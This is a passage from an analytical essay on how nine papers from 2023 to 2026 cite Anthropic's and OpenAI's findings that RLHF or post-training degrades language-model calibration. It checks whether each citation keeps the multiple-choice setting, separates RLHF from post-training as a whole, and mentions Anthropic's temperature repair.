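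Even if GPT-4 made fewer false statements after post-training, the plots could not show that losing calibration was the reason. OpenAI also added supervised fine-tuning data and rewarded some refusals, and either change could have reduced false statements without affecting the probabilities of the letters A to D. Those probabilities could also have been sharpened by other changes that did not reduce false statements.

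Anthropic's temperature adjustment is another reason to treat the two effects separately. It doesn't change which letter is most probable under the policy, so a developer who always takes that letter can use the adjustment to recover much of the lost calibration on multiple-choice questions without any more errors.

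## How later papers cite the two results

Later papers often leave out Anthropic's temperature adjustment when they cite its experiment. Many introductions also combine the two results into a single finding that RLHF makes language models badly calibrated, although Anthropic tested policies trained with RLHF and OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training.

### Nine citing sentences

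Nine papers from 2023 to 2026 on the confidence of post-trained models show how this happens. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that take images as well as text, and the other eight concern only text. The nine were chosen for their subject matter, without a search of everything that cites Anthropic or OpenAI, so they are not a representative sample. Comparing them can show that a simplification occurs, but not how common it is.

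Most of the nine papers cite the results more than once, so the table uses the sentence in each paper that describes a finding most directly. A sentence counts as keeping the setting if it mentions multiple-choice questions, and as separating the stages of training if it links Anthropic's result to RLHF and OpenAI's to post-training as a whole. The temperature check applies only to papers that cite Anthropic, because OpenAI reported no fix. The last column gives the term each sentence uses, because both companies wrote about calibration in general and left readers to infer the overconfidence.

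| Paper | Source cited | Keeps the multiple-choice setting | Separates RLHF from post-training | Mentions the temperature repair | Miscalibration or overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Both | No | No | No | Miscalibration only |
| *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* | Both | No | No | No | Miscalibration only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Miscalibration only |
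| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Both, kept apart |
| Leng and colleagues | Both | No | No | No | Overconfidence only |
| Xiao and colleagues | OpenAI | No | No | Not applicable | Miscalibration only |
| *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* | OpenAI | No | Yes | Not applicable | Overconfidence only |
| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Both | No | Partly | No | Miscalibration only |
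| Xie and colleagues | Anthropic | No | Yes | Denies that there was one | Miscalibration only |

None of the citing sentences passes all four checks. The "partly" rating goes to the Mainz researchers, who write that post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, degrades calibration. This claim fits OpenAI's comparison but is broader than what Anthropic tested.

### Cautious and confident versions

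The earliest of the nine papers is also one of the most cautious. Tian and colleagues write in their abstract that "some studies have suggested" that RLHF models have very poorly calibrated probabilities, and they call this a "perceived weakness". In their introduction, they write that RLHF models "may sacrifice" calibration, and later that OpenAI's report has "raised the question" of whether RLHF does harm. This caution suits the evidence, which consisted of one quick experiment and two plots. But Tian and colleagues also suggest that the models give up calibration to follow users' instructions more closely, a trade-off that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured.

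*Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* makes a much firmer claim in its abstract, that calibration "degrades significantly" after RLHF. OpenAI's caption also uses the word "significantly", but OpenAI was writing about one model, one set of questions and post-training as a whole. The abstract is about large language models in general and RLHF specifically.

In their introduction, the Stanford researchers cite OpenAI, Tian and Kadavath for this claim. These sources overlap: Tian and colleagues partly relied on the other two, and their own evidence came from comparing the base and chat versions of one Llama 2 model. The ATS experiments cover only chat models, with no base versions for comparison, so they can show that the chat models were miscalibrated but not that RLHF was responsible.

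A later paper can also drop an earlier paper's hedge. Tian and colleagues mention "concerns that RLHF may cause systematic overconfidence". In 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote that Tian and colleagues "showed that RLHF causes systematic overconfidence". The Llama 2 comparison cannot support that claim, because the chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Leng and colleagues cite Anthropic and OpenAI for the statement that RLHF models "tend to exhibit overconfidence". Neither company used those words, but the statement is a fair reading of OpenAI's bar chart and of the direction of Anthropic's temperature change. They add that the cause may be sharpened output distributions, which makes it clear that the earlier results were about token probabilities. This clarification is useful because their own experiments are about stated confidence.

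*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* correctly cites OpenAI for an effect of post-training rather than of RLHF alone, but its wording is less apt. It describes this effect as "often amplifying over-confidence" relative to pretrained models. "Amplifying" implies that the pretrained model was already overconfident, but the pretrained GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated.

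Xiao and colleagues write that poor calibration after preference training was "initially observed in GPT-4 with RLHF", but Anthropic had reported it eight months earlier. In their review of earlier work, Xiao and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper as an example of using auxiliary models to improve calibration, but don't mention that Anthropic also tested RLHF policies.

### The missing temperature

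The abstract of the Anthropic paper doesn't mention RLHF, so anyone citing the miscalibration must have read further or taken it from another paper. Kadavath and colleagues present the problem and the fix together in their list of contributions and in the heading of the relevant section, "RLHF Policy Miscalibration Can Be Remediated with a Temperature Tuning". The limitations section leaves out the fix, so only a researcher who relied on that section would have some excuse for citing the problem alone.

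Xie and colleagues not only leave out Anthropic's temperature fix but also say, in listing how their work differs from Anthropic's, that Anthropic did not "provide methods to restore calibration". The heading of Anthropic's section on the fix contradicts this. They are right that Anthropic did not compare supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, and they would have been right to say that it did not try to restore calibration through further training, as they do. The error matters because adjusting a single temperature requires less computation than any other alternative to the supervised fine-tuning they propose, and readers would want to know how the two compare.

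In *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Stanford researchers credit ordinary temperature scaling to Guo and colleagues and argue that a single temperature often leaves RLHF models overconfident. They omit Anthropic's more favourable result, so readers who don't already know about it won't see the disagreement.

Tian and colleagues cite Anthropic, among others, for the finding that large pretrained models are very well calibrated when combined with temperature scaling. But in the Anthropic paper, Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature for the RLHF policies, not for the pretrained models, which hardly needed it. The citation wrongly suggests that the RLHF models had no such fix.

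Only Zhou and colleagues describe the repair. In an appendix, they call raising the temperature a "recognized mitigation strategy" for miscalibrated RLHF models, citing Anthropic, and repeat Anthropic's explanation of the miscalibration. "Recognized" is a strong word for a remedy with a single citation, but their account is otherwise accurate, and they appropriately say only that a higher temperature "could help".

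They don't mention that Anthropic's remedy, a higher temperature, was for multiple-choice answers. When it did not fix the confident phrasing in their own test, they sensibly concluded that the calibration of a model's probabilities is separate from the calibration of its language. A reader who knew only the first sentence of the appendix might instead think the test had failed to replicate Anthropic's result.

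### Fine-tuning on images

Only Chen and colleagues mention the multiple-choice setting. They write that, according to the Anthropic paper, aligned models are poorly calibrated because they are overly confident on "logit-based multiple-choice questions". Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities, so the phrase also makes clear that the result is not about stated confidence. The wording also handles the link between miscalibration and overconfidence well, since it gives overconfidence as the reason for the poor calibration.

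But they describe the aligned models as products of "fine-tuning or reinforcement learning", and Anthropic's experiment covered only policies trained with RLHF. Their own results show that other kinds of fine-tuning can have a different effect. They tested three models on MMBench, a set of questions about images, before and after fine-tuning on instructions that involve pictures:

- The ECE of LLaVA-7B fell from 0.118 to 0.075.
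- The ECE of LLaVA-13B fell from 0.235 to 0.101.
- The ECE of Qwen-VL fell from 0.137 to 0.079.

Average confidence rose in all three models, as one might expect from the text-only research, but all three had started out underconfident. LLaVA-7B, for example, was right on 54.2% of questions with an average confidence of 44.8%. After fine-tuning, it was right on 74.1% with an average confidence of 75.7%. On other sets of image questions, results improved more often than they worsened.

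These results do not contradict OpenAI's. Chen and colleagues call the earlier LLaVA models pretrained, but the language component of those models was Vicuna, which had already been fine-tuned. The first stage of LLaVA's training left Vicuna unchanged and only connected it to an image encoder. So "pretrained" means something different here than in OpenAI's left panel, and a sentence that cites both papers for the effect of "fine-tuning" would combine two different comparisons.

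### Five references for one claim

*Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* opens its related-work section with a claim about the literature on calibration, "particularly highlighting the degradation in calibration post-RLHF". It then cites Lin and colleagues (2022), Park and Caragea (2022), Kadavath and colleagues (2022), Xiao and colleagues (2022, not the group that developed CFT) and Kuhn and colleagues (2023).

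A year earlier, Tian and colleagues had cited the same five papers in the same order, but only to say that several studies had examined the calibration of large language models. They wrote that existing studies focus on models trained "purely with unsupervised learning", and named only the Anthropic paper as an exception, one that "briefly" examines RLHF models.

What other papers report about the remaining four fits this:

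- **Lin and colleagues** trained language models to express their confidence in words on arithmetic problems, according to Kadavath and colleagues. This was supervised fine-tuning, so Tian's phrase "purely with unsupervised learning" is not quite right for it, but it was not RLHF either.
- **Park and Caragea** announce in their title that they study "pre-trained language models".
- **Xiao and colleagues** found, in Tian's summary, that pretrained models combined with temperature scaling are very well calibrated.
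- **Kuhn and colleagues** appear in the same summary with the same finding. They are better known for semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that groups a model's answers by meaning.

The papers by Lin and by Park and Caragea came out in the spring of 2022, before Anthropic's in July, so neither could have been a response to Anthropic's result.

The Stanford researchers most likely reused the earlier list and wrote a new summary that didn't fit it. Eric Mitchell and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both papers, and both related-work sections turn next to how well dialogue models express uncertainty, citing the same two papers. Most readers will connect the five references with the words about RLHF, because they come straight after them. A charitable reader could take them to support only the first half of the sentence, which says that researchers have discussed the difficulty of keeping language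 models calibrated.

The claim still has support despite the mistake, because the introduction of the same paper cites OpenAI, Tian and Kadavath, all on models that had gone through post-training. But the mistake makes the evidence look stronger, since someone who counts references finds seven different papers behind the claim instead of three. One of the three is Anthropic's paper, which described the damage as largely repairable.

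### "Poor generalization" on a conference poster

Xiao and colleagues presented their work on restoring calibration at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their poster includes the line "Preference Alignment leads to Poor Generalization (GPT-4 technical Report)". Generalization usually means how well a model performs on data that differ from its training data, so the line appears to cite OpenAI's report as evidence of a loss of ability.

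OpenAI discusses the plots in terms of calibration and doesn't mention performance on new kinds of problems. The exam results in the same report are closer to a test of ability, and the average score barely changed after RLHF.

The paper behind the poster does not make the claim either. In it, Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI for poor calibration. They use the word "generalizes" to describe nearly the opposite of poor generalization, saying that preference collapse "undesirably generalizes" to multiple-choice questions. The poster describes the same effect in an entry on "Multiple-Choice Generalization".

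The poster's authors therefore probably wrote "generalization" when they meant "calibration". Posters are compressed and receive little checking, and the rest of this one is about calibration, so a visitor who read all of it would probably have understood. Someone who copied only that line would attribute to OpenAI a finding it did not report. Of all the wordings compared here, this one is furthest from its source and least reflects what its authors thought.

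### Which simplifications change the meaning

The introduction to a paper on a new calibration method has to explain briefly why the method is useful. A sentence or two of background is normal, and nobody expects it to include the number of bins or the wording of the prompt. Later experiments may also support a broader claim than the cited ones do. For example, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the Mainz researchers state that post-training significantly degrades calibration, and then test six models on MMLU with the same plain prompt before and after it. The ECE rose in all six, with the smallest increase from 0.057 to 0.080, for Llama 3.1 70B, and the largest from 0.062 to 0.384, for Gemma 3 4B. These results would support their opening claim even without the citations, at least for multiple-choice questions.

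This defence supports the claim more than it justifies the citation. A measurement from 2026 can strengthen the case that post-training harms calibration in general, but it does not change what OpenAI measured in 2023.

Lack of space is also only a partial excuse. This 26-word sentence would pass all four checks: "Anthropic found its RLHF policies miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, an error that one temperature largely fixed, and OpenAI found GPT-4 worse calibrated on MMLU after post-training." The corresponding sentence in the introduction of *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* has 31 words, not counting references.

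Some of the simplifications do little harm. "Significantly" is OpenAI's own word. "Overconfidence" is more specific than what either company wrote, but both companies' evidence suggests it, so a reader who takes the claim from Leng and colleagues learns something true about the tested models.

Leaving out the multiple-choice setting is more misleading when a paper goes on to measure confidence in a different way. For written answers, the Stanford researchers defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the response. Neither Anthropic's result nor OpenAI's shows how RLHF affects that measure, but the general statement in the introduction makes overconfidence on it look like a known problem. Papers on stated confidence are misleading in the same way unless they explain the difference, as Leng and colleagues do.

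Writing "RLHF" for OpenAI's "post-training" changes the stated cause. A developer who blames RLHF will look for a remedy in the reward model or the reinforcement learning, but if supervised fine-tuning caused much of the miscalibration, it would be better to start with the demonstrations. The Mainz researchers cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that supports this possibility. It identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main drivers of miscalibration. OpenAI's two panels cannot show which stage of post-training was responsible in GPT-4, but a sentence that names RLHF implies that they do.

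Omitting the temperature repair probably has the largest practical effect, because "degraded" alone suggests that a post-trained model's probabilities are no longer of much use. The Mainz researchers write that the poor calibration of these probabilities led several groups to ask models for their confidence in words instead. Tian and colleagues gave poor calibration as one of their two reasons. The other was that companies often don't publish token probabilities, which doesn't apply to open models. Someone with an open model and a few hundred labelled questions could fit a temperature first to see whether the probabilities were good enough to use.
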